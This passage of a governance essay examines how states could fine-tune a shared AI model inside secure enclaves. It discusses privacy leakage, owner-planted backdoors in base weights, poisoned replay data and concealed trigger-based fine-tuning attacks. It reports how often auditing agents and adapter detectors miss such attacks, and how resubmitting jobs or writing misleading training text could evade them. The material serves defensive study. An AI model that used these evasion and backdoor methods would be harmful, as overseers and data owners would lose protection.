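Memorised text is a bigger concern, and findings differ on how much of it LoRA leaks. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA highly resistant to extraction, even when looser matches counted as memorised. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) found that LoRA did not prevent memorisation of personal identifiers, with results similar to those without LoRA.

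The second study trained on its data 20 times, which gives a model many chances to memorise it. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* also warns that different measures of memorisation can lead to very different conclusions. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation increased with LoRA rank and then levelled off. A single pass at a low rank should therefore leak less, but a state shouldn't rely on LoRA alone to protect secret files.

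A state could test its own adapter before letting others use it. A common test, membership inference, checks whether an attacker can tell that a particular record was in the training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) found that such tests can miss the records that are easiest to extract, so the state should also try to extract text directly.

### When the owner has rigged the base model

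The beneficiary can't inspect the base weights, so it can't easily rule out that the owner has trained them to leak its data. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows that the supplier of a base model can train a backdoor into it. If someone else then fine-tunes the model on private data, the supplier can extract some of that data by querying the fine-tuned model.

A published hash of the weights doesn't protect against this, because the model that the owner promised could itself contain the backdoor.

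*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that poisoning the training data made fine-tuned models leak more of the instructions they were trained on. Models leaked less when training counted only errors in the responses, but poisoning still increased the leak by some measures. If the owner supplies replay data to prevent forgetting, it could poison that data.

To exploit this kind of backdoor, the owner has to query the adapted model or obtain the adapter. The beneficiary can prevent both by having the enclave encrypt the adapter with the beneficiary's key and accept queries only from the beneficiary's users. But the owner also wants to test the adapted model for weakened safeguards. Those tests would have to run inside the enclave and return only a few fixed results, because the owner could use the backdoor if it were free to choose the queries.

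### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible adapters,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here P is probability, ε sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 1, adding a record can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from that allowance. If ε is 8, the factor is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee is much weaker.

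The usual method computes a separate gradient for each record and scales down any that exceed a fixed length. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise and updates the adapter. The scaling limits how much any one record can change the adapter, and the noise hides the small change that remains.

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 5,000 mathematics problems and a rigged base model. Extraction fell substantially, but training took about 1.5 times as much memory and time. At that ratio, the reference job for a 41-billion-weight model would take about 12 minutes on eight protected GPUs instead of 7.7. The extra time hardly matters, but the method also reduced accuracy, which is why the paper describes it as far from practical.

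The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If the Norwegian library protects each article separately, a name that appears in 50 articles gets much weaker protection, because the effective ε can be 50 times as large. Protecting every name or source as a unit would require more noise. Noise affects small collections most because it is spread over fewer records. An adapter trained on an agency's few thousand messages in a rare dialect might therefore fail to learn much of what the agency wanted.

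*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* offers a narrower protection that aims to keep more of the model's ability. It smooths the fine-tuned model's predictions so that they reveal less of the training text. In tests with random strings planted in the training data, the protected model revealed no more about these strings than chance would explain in five of six settings. Because the method works on predictions, anyone who held the adapter could run it without the smoothing. The method would suit a state that lets many officials query an adapted model but keeps the adapter inside the enclave.

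## Can harmful adaptation be detected without reading a state's data?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. A ministry that trains a shared model on harmless letters may end up with a model that refuses fewer dangerous requests, and a hostile state could cause this deliberately. The owner therefore has good reason to read the training text for every adaptation job and test the resulting model. But a security agency that trains in an enclave to hide its intercepted messages from the owner won't accept an inspector who can read them.

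### What Microsoft checks

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks. Before training, software scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, the software simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful. The customer learns which categories caused the failure but can't change the thresholds. Microsoft says it keeps only the final assessment, "deployable or not deployable".

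An agreement between states could use the same kind of verdict. But Microsoft runs its checks on its own machines, so the customer has to trust the company with the text.

A content filter can also block text because of its subject, even when its purpose is harmless. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked for help after Microsoft's filter stopped a job because the data contained violence. Ayala's organisation needed the violent examples to train a classifier, software that sorts material into categories. It already had permission to change the filters on its deployed models, but that didn't cover training data. Nobody posted an answer. A year of Norwegian newspapers or a security agency's files would also contain plenty of violence.

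### Auditing agents

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to inspect fine-tuning jobs. It could read the training examples, get summaries of the whole dataset, and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. It could also write and run code, and test the fine-tuned model's safety with 330 harmful requests, either in standard form or adapted to what it had found in the data. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

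Egler and colleagues tested this auditor on eight harmful models, each made with a different type of attack, and five benign ones. The harmful models were hard to detect because no single training example looked harmful, and some behaved normally unless a request took a particular form. The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits, 20 per model for each set of tools.

The auditor caught 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate when it had every tool available. The table shows how much the detection rate depended on seeing the data.

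| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught, at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 1.4% |
| The standard safety test | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Data, questions and an adapted test | 47.7% |
| Data, questions, an adapted test, summaries and code | 56.2% |

An owner that had agreed never to look at the data and relied only on the standard test would have missed four out of five harmful jobs.

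The 1% rate is uncertain because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models. One was a model for Kashmiri, a language with little training text, and it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Its answers were not very helpful or coherent, but an auditor that gives such a model a high score isn't entirely wrong. Adapters for Icelandic or Nynorsk could raise similar alarms.

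### Two hundred jobs

If the beneficiaries run 200 adaptation jobs in a year and four are harmful, the auditor would catch about two of the four (4 × 0.562) and miss the other two. It would also raise about two false alarms (196 × 0.01) among the 196 harmless jobs. Only about half of its alarms would be correct, so an alarm would be a weak basis for accusing another state of breaking an agreement.

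Lowering the threshold helps very little. At a 5% false positive rate, the auditor caught 60.1% of the harmful jobs. In the example, it would still catch about two, but it would raise ten false alarms.

A state can improve its odds of evading detection by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, a state that tried three times would have an 82% chance of getting at least one job through undetected. An agreement would need to limit resubmissions and treat repeated alarms from one beneficiary as evidence in themselves.

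Egler and colleagues got better results by running ten audits of each job and giving the reports to another agent, which could investigate further. When the agents could only read the data and question the models, this caught 49.4% of harmful jobs without any false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A current model would probably be a better auditor than Sonnet 4, which is old by now, but attackers have better models too.

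### Inspecting the adapter instead of the data

Two methods from 2026 look for signs of harmful training in the finished model, so they don't need the beneficiary's text. Both papers report AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen harmful model above a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10 to 30 prompts and compares their activations in a middle layer. A separate small network, trained on the original model, filters out differences that only reflect writing style. On a model with 0.5 billion weights, this method achieved an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. Methods that examine the model's answers detected nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. However, *CANARY*'s AUROC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86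 for models trained with rank-4 LoRA, and Parekh did not test any model with 70 billion weights or more.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, present TRACE, a method that examines only how training changed the weights. It needs reference adapters for the same base model, some trained to comply with harmful requests, some to refuse them, and some to do ordinary useful tasks. TRACE averages each kind, combines the refusal and useful-task averages into one harmless reference, and finds the mixture of harmful and harmless references that best fits the unknown adapter. The score is the harmful reference's share of that mixture. For example, a mixture with 0.2 of the harmful reference and 0.6 of the harmless one scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25.

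To find the mixture, TRACE measures how similar two adapters are by multiplying the matching entries of BA and B′A′ and summing the products. It can get the same total from two much smaller matrices, BᵀB′ and AA′ᵀ, which are 16 × 16 for rank-16 adapters. Neither matrix includes W, so a program could score an adapter without the beneficiary's text or the base weights. The owner would need to train a few deliberately harmful adapters in advance as references, and guard them.

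Across four models with seven or eight billion weights each, TRACE averaged an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00, depending on the test. The lowest figure unexpectedly came from the test whose data most resembled the references. TRACE's score rose steadily with the share of harmful examples, and this held on two of the models after training on 10,000 mixed examples.

Bao and colleagues tested CANARY too, and got an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.73. They used rank-8 adapters, which may explain part of the gap, since Parekh had found that LoRA makes detection harder.

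These scores can't be compared directly with the auditing agent's, whose AUROC never exceeded 0.87, because most of the harmful examples in the TRACE tests were openly harmful, while Egler and colleagues chose concealed attacks. On models that misbehave only when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, TRACE scored 0.232, so it usually ranked the harmful model as the safer one. Adding reference adapters made with the same kind of trigger raised this to 0.721. TRACE could therefore catch careless or accidental damage with few resources, but a determined state could probably evade it. It has not been tested on reinforcement learning or on models with more than 32 billion weights.

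### Screening inside the enclave

Auditing agents work best when they can read the data, and an enclave could let a program read it without revealing it to the model's owner. The enclave already holds the base weights, the training text and the new adapter. A screening program could read the text before training, question the adapted model afterwards and release only a verdict. Attestation would let both sides check that the enclave is running the agreed program.

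A screening model needn't take long to read the text. If it is the same size as the shared model, a forward pass through 10 million tokens takes about half as much arithmetic as training the adapter.

A verdict has to convey much less information than an ordinary answer. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put language models in an enclave with private documents and let outsiders ask questions. The enclave kept the server's operator out, but hostile questions could make the models reveal secrets in up to 100% of cases. Extra training and a second model that checked and rewrote the answers reduced this to between 0% and 5%. A screening program can avoid most of this risk by never releasing free text, including the auditor's explanation of its score.

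### Who writes the screening program?

If the owner writes the program alone, the owner could include a question unrelated to safety, such as whether the files mention a particular submarine. If the beneficiary writes it, the program might overlook whatever the beneficiary wants to hide. They could write it together, but the owner will want to keep its test questions secret because, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains, a developer that knows the questions can train a model to behave safely only on them.

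*Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each side may black out parts of its code if those parts can use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data over the network or otherwise leak secrets. The owner could then hide its questions, while the beneficiary could check that the hidden code can't export text. But the hidden code could still influence the verdict, so the submarine question remains possible.

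A model could also read the hidden code. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) suggests a public model inside the enclave could check private code against concerns the user has helped write. The paper calls this a "soft guarantee" because the model can make mistakes.

The parties also have to choose which model acts as auditor. If it belongs to the owner, the beneficiary may suspect bias. Both sides could study an open-weight model in advance, but Egler and colleagues found that one such model, Qwen 2.5 72B, was worse than Sonnet 4 at recognising attacks. Newer open models are much stronger. The training text might also contain passages written to mislead the auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their auditor and failed, but they expect that a sophisticated attacker might succeed. *Mechanisms to Verify International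 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a mutually trusted AI inspector as very useful, but says it depends on the technology developing favourably.

### What a verdict reveals

A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit of information. This is harmless if the question is always the same, but not if the owner can change it for every job, because twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million. The parties should therefore fix the program in advance, use the same version for every beneficiary and limit how often it can run on the same data.

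Naming the category that caused a failure, as Microsoft does, would help an honest beneficiary correct its data, but it would also reveal something about the files to the owner. The enclave could encrypt the category so that only the beneficiary can read it, and send the owner the verdict alone.

The time a check takes can also leak information, since an auditor that finds something suspicious may investigate for longer. Duddu and He addressed a similar problem by making every answer the same number of tokens, with padding where necessary. A screening program could release its verdict at a fixed time instead.

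Verdicts tell the beneficiary something too. By submitting slightly different datasets, a hostile state could find out how much harmful material gets through.

### Appeals

False alarms will happen, so a beneficiary needs a way to contest a verdict. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that a dataset that had passed OpenAI's safety tests now failed them with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, and that the developer might need to wait a day or two to try again. A state that had planned a public service around its adapter would want to know which version of the test had changed and why.

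Duddu and He's system offers a basis for appeals. The enclave signs hashes of the data, the model and the output, which identify what was examined without revealing its contents. If a beneficiary appeals, a review panel could run a different auditor on data with the same hash. For secret files, a reviewer with security clearance from the beneficiary could read the flagged passages on the beneficiary's premises. The hash would prevent the beneficiary from substituting cleaner text.

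The owner should also be able to appeal against a pass, for instance if the adapted model later behaves dangerously. The body that runs the checks need not decide the penalty in either case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies compliance with nuclear agreements but mostly refers apparent violations to states for enforcement. The agreement should specify which uses are allowed, such as whether a security agency may have a model that refuses fewer requests, rather than leaving this to a screening program.

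### Proving how the adapter was trained

Checking a dataset does little good if the trainer can then use a different one. An enclave prevents this as long as its hardware protection holds. *VeriLoRA* offers a mathematical alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The trainer publishes commitments to the base weights, the adapter and the data. A commitment hides these values but prevents the trainer from changing them later. The trainer then proves that every step of LoRA training follows from the committed values.

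Redoing all the matrix multiplications would take the checker too long, so *VeriLoRA* turns each matrix into a polynomial. If the trainer claims a false product, the polynomials on the two sides of the equation differ, and two different low-degree polynomials are equal at very few points. The checker tests the equation at random points chosen from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. For functions such as softmax, the trainer proves that the values appear in public tables with 65,536 entries each.

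Liao, Wang and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights, using one A100 graphics processor. The table shows how long a training step on a single example took for the fastest and slowest models.

| | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | OPT, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Making the commitments | 156 seconds | 554 seconds |
| Proving the step | 122 seconds | 249 seconds |
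| Checking the proof | 1.9 seconds | 3.7 seconds |

They describe proving as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training. Their figures for the smaller model suggest a smaller slowdown, since a normal step took 0.89 seconds and the proof took about 137 times as long. If each of the ten thousand articles in the reference job counts as one example, proving would take about 14 days for the smaller model and 29 for the larger. Checking would take 5 to 10 hours. These estimates leave out the commitments.

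The proof shows that the stated procedure produced a particular adapter from particular weights and data. It would be just as valid if the data were harmful instructions, because the training computation is the same for any text. The proof is useful for showing that a finished adapter was trained on a screened dataset.

*VeriLoRA* also hides the weights and data only from the checker. The trainer has to see both, which neither the owner nor the beneficiary may do in a shared-model agreement. Training would therefore still have to run in an enclave. The proof would then mainly protect against faulty or compromised hardware changing the result, but it wouldn't stop that hardware from leaking secrets.

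### Testing the adapted model

The enclave can also test the adapted model before anyone uses it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which an auditor and a regulator agree on test code and questions, and an enclave runs them on a secret model. The enclave publishes a single result, signed together with hashes of the model and the test. When someone later uses the model, the enclave runs it only if its hash matches the signed one.

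For adapters, this could serve as a licence. The machines that hold the base weights would accept only adapters with a signed pass, so a beneficiary couldn't test one adapter and run another. Any further training would change the adapter's hash, so it would need a new test.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was expensive because it ran an eight-billion-weight model on CPUs. They put its cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices per 100,000 tokens, $5.80 for the prototype and $0.12 for a GPU, give a ratio of 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for a CPU without an enclave. Neither ratio matters much now that protected GPUs can run models with almost no loss of speed.

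Choosing what to ask is harder. Egler and colleagues' results suggest that a standard test misses most hidden attacks, and that the best questions come from studying the training data. Letting an agent inside the enclave study that data and choose the tests would therefore be more useful than using a fixed list, provided the owner can't steer the agent into extracting the beneficiary's text.

### Monitoring the model in use

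Some harmful behaviour will get past any test, so it is worth monitoring the adapted model afterwards. Egler and colleagues left this monitoring to future work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring deployed models as difficult because inspectors must know about every copy. It suggests keeping the weights inside a secure data centre and watching that centre closely. Non-release already keeps the weights inside such a centre, so every question to the adapted model must pass through a machine the agreement covers.

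The questions themselves may be secret, so the monitor would also have to run in the enclave. It could block dangerous answers and report only a monthly count, rounded so that it reveals little about any one user.

Monitoring can slow a service down. In Duddu and He's system, a model with eight billion weights checked each answer for leaked secrets, reasoning step by step before deciding. The check took 8.6 seconds, while generating the answer took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds. Checking for dangerous content might take about as long. A simpler classifier would be faster, and checking several answers together reduces the time per answer.

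False alarms add up here as well. If officials ask 100,000 questions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will raise 100 false alarms a day. A sudden rise in the number of daily alarms would be better evidence of a harmful adapter than any single alarm.

### Limiting accidental damage

Most beneficiaries will not want to weaken the safeguards, so preventing accidental weakening is better for them than a failed test. One existing defence is to mix safety examples into the training data, which the owner could do by including refusals in the replay data it supplies against forgetting. Bao and colleagues' experiments suggest why this might help. When they trained on the same harmful requests but with refusals as the answers, the adapter's harm score stayed low and generally fell as the share of such requests grew.

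*Antibody* (2026) instead changes the training method so that harmful examples influence the gradient less. It is designed for a provider that controls training but receives mixed data from customers, some of whom may have included harmful examples by accident. A training program in an enclave could apply such a method without showing anyone the text.

The operator can also repair a model after training. Parekh identified 16 internal features that harmful training had strengthened in the 0.5-billion-weight model, and switched them off while the model ran. The share of harmful answers fell from 70% to 10%, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. Switching off features doesn't change the adapter, so the repair would work only if the beneficiary had to use the adapter on machines that apply it. Switching off features in a frontier model might also damage skills that a test of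 text prediction doesn't measure.

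## What would an adaptation right have to contain, and would it be worth having?

A screening program can enforce a rule about adaptation only after governments have written it. OpenAI could wind down its fine-tuning service because it had promised its customers very little. An adaptation right would oblige the owner of a shared model to keep running adaptation jobs for the states entitled to them. Writers on AI sharing disagree about whether owners should accept such a duty and how much a state would gain from it.

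### Three views of adaptation without the weights

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* most directly supports controlled adaptation. In its plan for an allied project, licensed companies or public agencies in member states could fine-tune the shared model for particular uses. The paper compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations. Inspectors would check that licensees weren't copying the model or training it to do dangerous things, much as they check that power stations aren't diverting fuel.

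Those licensed bodies would hold the weights, which a beneficiary could not do under non-release. But if inspectors can make adaptation by those bodies acceptable, adaptation should be easier to accept inside an enclave, where the state never has the weights. This is an inference that the paper does not make.

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that limits on fine-tuning may fall hardest on people who need a model to work in a language with little training text. They also suggest fine-tuning services as a reversible kind of access, since an owner can close a service after a mistake but can't recall published weights. On this view, the reason to withhold weights is to prevent an irreversible loss, and a controlled adaptation job doesn't cause one.

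The case for giving beneficiaries only prompts and retrieval has to be pieced together from work on other questions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken an open-weight model's safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change. That warning applies here too. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) warn in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that wider access to powerful models increases the threat of misuse.

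An owner could use this to make a strong case for refusing adapters. A prompt leaves the model as the owner tested it, and the operator can delete a prompt that causes trouble. Every adapter creates a new model that somebody has to test, and harmful ones are hard to detect. The auditing agent described earlier caught only 56% of concealed attacks. Better base models are also reducing the need for adapters.

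This argument is persuasive for a tax office that wants answers based on the current tax code, because retrieval can supply the code, but it is weaker for an agency working with a rare dialect. It also rests on the assumption that a state unable to adapt the shared model will do without an adapted model. But the state could adapt an open-weight model at home, where nobody would screen the fine-tuning job.

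Other writers object to the dependence that sharing creates. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) says that "sharing" may mirror dependency, and calls for forms of access that don't rely too heavily on American or Chinese control. Dennis and colleagues argue that powerful states could use shared AI to push weaker ones into policies against their interests. Neither work discusses adapters, but the same concern applies. A state that builds a school tutor and a court summariser on a shared model has more to lose with each new adapter, so the right to adapt could deepen its dependence.

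Access can also end without anyone deciding to end it. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) describes strikes on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026. The resulting outages spread through banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict.

Better screening might persuade an owner who thinks adaptation is too risky, but it would not answer Wiaterek and Snoeij's objection, which concerns who controls the model. The terms of the right would have to address that objection.

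### Purposes and approval

An agreement could list the purposes it permits or those it forbids. A list of permitted purposes is safer for the owner, but a state with a need nobody foresaw would have to renegotiate.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a need of this kind. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. A disease-control agency abroad might also need answers about dangerous pathogens that the model's owner would deny to almost everyone else. A list of forbidden purposes with exceptions for named institutions would let the agency get those answers without depending on the owner's goodwill.

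The screening program could approve most jobs automatically, leaving officials to review only the ones it flagged. At the error rates in the earlier example, it would flag about four of 200 jobs a year, so a small panel could hear every case. The agreement could require a job to go ahead unless the panel gave a written reason for refusal within, for instance, ten working days.

The key holders also have to act, because the enclave can't decrypt the base weights without them. If unlocking the weights requires shares from t of the n key holders, any t of them can collude to steal the weights, and any n − t + 1 can block a job by refusing to take part.

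| Shares needed | Holders who could steal the weights together | Refusals that would block a job |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |

Raising the threshold from three of five holders to four makes theft harder, but it lets the owner and one ally block every job. Adding holders protects against both dangers, though each new holder is another organisation for thieves to attack. The agreement would also have to specify who replaces a holder that keeps refusing approved jobs.

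### Quotas, custody and cost

A quota on training time would matter little, because the reference job takes about one GPU-hour for a model with 41 billion weights. A state would get more from guaranteed capacity to run its adapted model afterwards, including at busy times. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests modelling an allied AI project on the American F-35 fighter programme, which placed its partners in three tiers. These reflected what each state paid, how much technology it received and how soon it got access. If an AI agreement copied this, the poorest members would get the least capacity, even though the model may handle their languages worst. A fixed minimum for every state, with more for those that pay, would be fairer.

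Adapters that leave the enclave need a separate quota. On the earlier estimate, 74 rounded rank-16 adapters would be enough for a thief to smuggle out a compressed copy of the model. If ten states each exported three adapters a year, the total would reach 60 in two years. At four a year it would reach 80, which is more than the thief would need. The Norwegian library could easily want four, because it has to remove listed articles from its corpus every three months and might retrain each time. It would be simpler to keep adapters inside the enclave by default and allow exports only for states with a special reason.

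A state that leaves its adapter there needs to know that nobody else can use or delete it. The enclave could encrypt the adapter with the state's key and store a second copy at another site. The state would also want someone other than the owner to be able to run its jobs. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reports that the US Defense Department seeks the rights to modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without the contractor's participation. Under non-release, a beneficiary could get a weaker version of those rights if an independent operator held the encrypted weights and took over when the owner withdrew. The owner would be reluctant to put its model on another set of machines, but without such an operator the right lasts only as long as the owner cooperates.

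Most of the cost would come from reviewing the training software, maintaining the screening tests and keeping old base models running. These costs hardly depend on how many jobs a state runs, so a common fund could cover them while each state pays for its own computing. Dennis and colleagues discuss three ways to help poorer countries pay for access to AI:

- public subsidies, like those donors provide for vaccines
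- export finance, of which the Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023
- lower prices in poorer countries, which leading AI companies weren't offering for their subscriptions in January 2025

At that time a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $240 a year everywhere, more than a fifth of average annual income in a low-income country. Dennis and colleagues also note that governments may subsidise AI to attract users to domestic systems. If the owner's government paid for the whole fund, it could threaten to stop paying.

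The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised states that gave up nuclear weapons a share in peaceful nuclear technology, but, as Stauffacher warns, many in the Global South think the nuclear powers have delivered less than they promised. The agreement should therefore commit money and computing capacity at the start, before beneficiaries have accepted all their obligations.

### A law that requires censorship

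Suppose a beneficiary's parliament makes it illegal to describe a massacre by the country's own army, and the education ministry orders an adapter to make a school tutor comply. Stauffacher proposes binding international rules only for extreme risks, such as loss of control over AI and its use for biological, cyber or military harm, and would leave states full discretion over content. The ministry could cite that discretion, but a state's freedom to regulate AI doesn't oblige a foreign owner to help it train a censored model.

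A rule against every adapter that withholds information would be too strict. Many democracies let courts keep the names of children or protected witnesses out of the news, and an adapter could make a model decline questions about those names without stating anything false. The agreement could allow adapters that make a model refuse to answer, as long as the user is notified of the refusal, but prohibit those that make it deny documented events. OpenAI's localisation policy requires a similar notice in ChatGPT.

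A program in the enclave could test for this by asking the base model and the adapted model the same factual questions in several languages. It would flag contradictions between their answers and refusals made without notice. The ministry in this example would object to the question about the massacre, so an independent panel, rather than the two sides, would have to choose the questions.

The purpose of a fine-tuning job may not reveal that the training data is politically slanted. A state with a censored press could ask for an ordinary language adapter and train it on ten years of its newspapers. The adapter might improve the model's grammar and also teach it the government's version of events, even though no one requested censorship. Refusing the job would deny the language's speakers a better model. Adding text in the same language by exiles or foreign broadcasters could reduce the slant,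 if the state agreed.

The ministry could still filter the tutor's answers on its own computers after they leave the enclave. So the agreement can't guarantee that pupils will learn about the massacre, even though it can keep the owner from having to train a model to deny it.

### A military use the owner refuses

A supplier and a government can fall out badly over permitted uses, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

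On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk or to compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk.

A Pentagon memorandum justified this by saying that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. But according to evidence in court, once Anthropic has supplied a model to the Pentagon's systems, it can't alter it, shut it down or read the questions put to it. The model doesn't change on its own, and updating it means replacing it with a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims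 on 27 August. It found that the government had retreated from its argument about hidden access, which left only its distrust of the company.

An appeals court in Washington reached a different result on a parallel declaration made under another law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court denied Anthropic's petitions on 25 September. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) reports that the judges ruled two to one that the Pentagon could lawfully blacklist the company immediately on urgent national security grounds. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the blacklisting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk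 Label* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings of this kind since 2018.

The dispute is imperfect evidence that the Pentagon feared sabotage. The district court concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and a senior official wrote to the company the day after the declaration that "we are very close here". But the concern is reasonable. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A supplier that can't interfere with today's model still decides how to train the next one, which its customer will eventually need.

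A foreign beneficiary would have more reason to worry than the Pentagon did. The Pentagon's supplier was subject to US law and couldn't reach the systems the model ran on. Under non-release, the shared model might run on the owner's premises. The agreement could give the beneficiary some of the same protection by requiring the owner to supply a specific version, identified by its hash, and not to alter it. The beneficiary would also need time to test each new version before switching, though these tests might miss hidden behaviour, as the section on screening showed.

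An adaptation right would also have to settle what happens when the owner rejects a use. "All lawful uses" would be a poor rule for an international agreement because each beneficiary writes its own laws and can change them later. Listing the forbidden military uses before anyone signs would be better. Each state could then see which uses the right excluded, and the owner couldn't add to the list in the middle of a war.

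The agreement should also avoid exceptions that require a phone call for permission in real time, because an armed force is unlikely to plan an operation that depends on one. A Pentagon official says Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to make such a call to cross one of the company's red lines.

Unlisted uses will still cause disputes, and a panel could settle some of them. If the owner says that its model picks out the wrong vehicles too often, the panel can test the model. But a test can't settle an objection to any machine choosing whom to kill, so the panel can then only apply the agreement as written. The panel would also have trouble enforcing its decisions. The district court noted that Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual, because the company had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. An owner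 that can't read a beneficiary's questions would be in the same position, unless a monitor inside the enclave checked for forbidden uses.

### Suspension and appeals

Rules on suspension could start from the American supply-chain law at issue in the district court. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's files didn't show what milder measures it had considered, which counted against it in court.

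An owner that wanted to suspend a beneficiary could face similar requirements. It would have to give its reasons in writing, explain why switching off one adapter wasn't enough, and notify the other members. The adapted model should keep running during an appeal unless the panel finds an urgent danger. Otherwise the owner could win by suspending access and waiting, since a hospital or tax office can't pause its work for the seven months Anthropic waited for its September ruling.

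An appeals panel that can overrule the owner may be the hardest term to obtain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* predicts that the US government would make the main decisions in an allied project. Other members would be consulted and could complain or leave, but they would probably have no formal vote.

Some states could bargain for more. The same paper notes that American allies control much of the supply chain for advanced chips, through companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, could also bargain for more. A small country with neither chips nor a large market would probably have to negotiate as part of a group.

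### When the owner replaces the base model

A right to adapt one version of a model would soon lose its value. An adapter's correction, BAx, is trained to work with particular base weights. In a new model, the earlier layers turn the same text into a different x, so the old A responds to the wrong features and the old B adds the wrong correction. If the new model is wider, the adapter can't run at all, because an A matrix with, for example, 8,192 columns can't multiply a list of 12,288 numbers.

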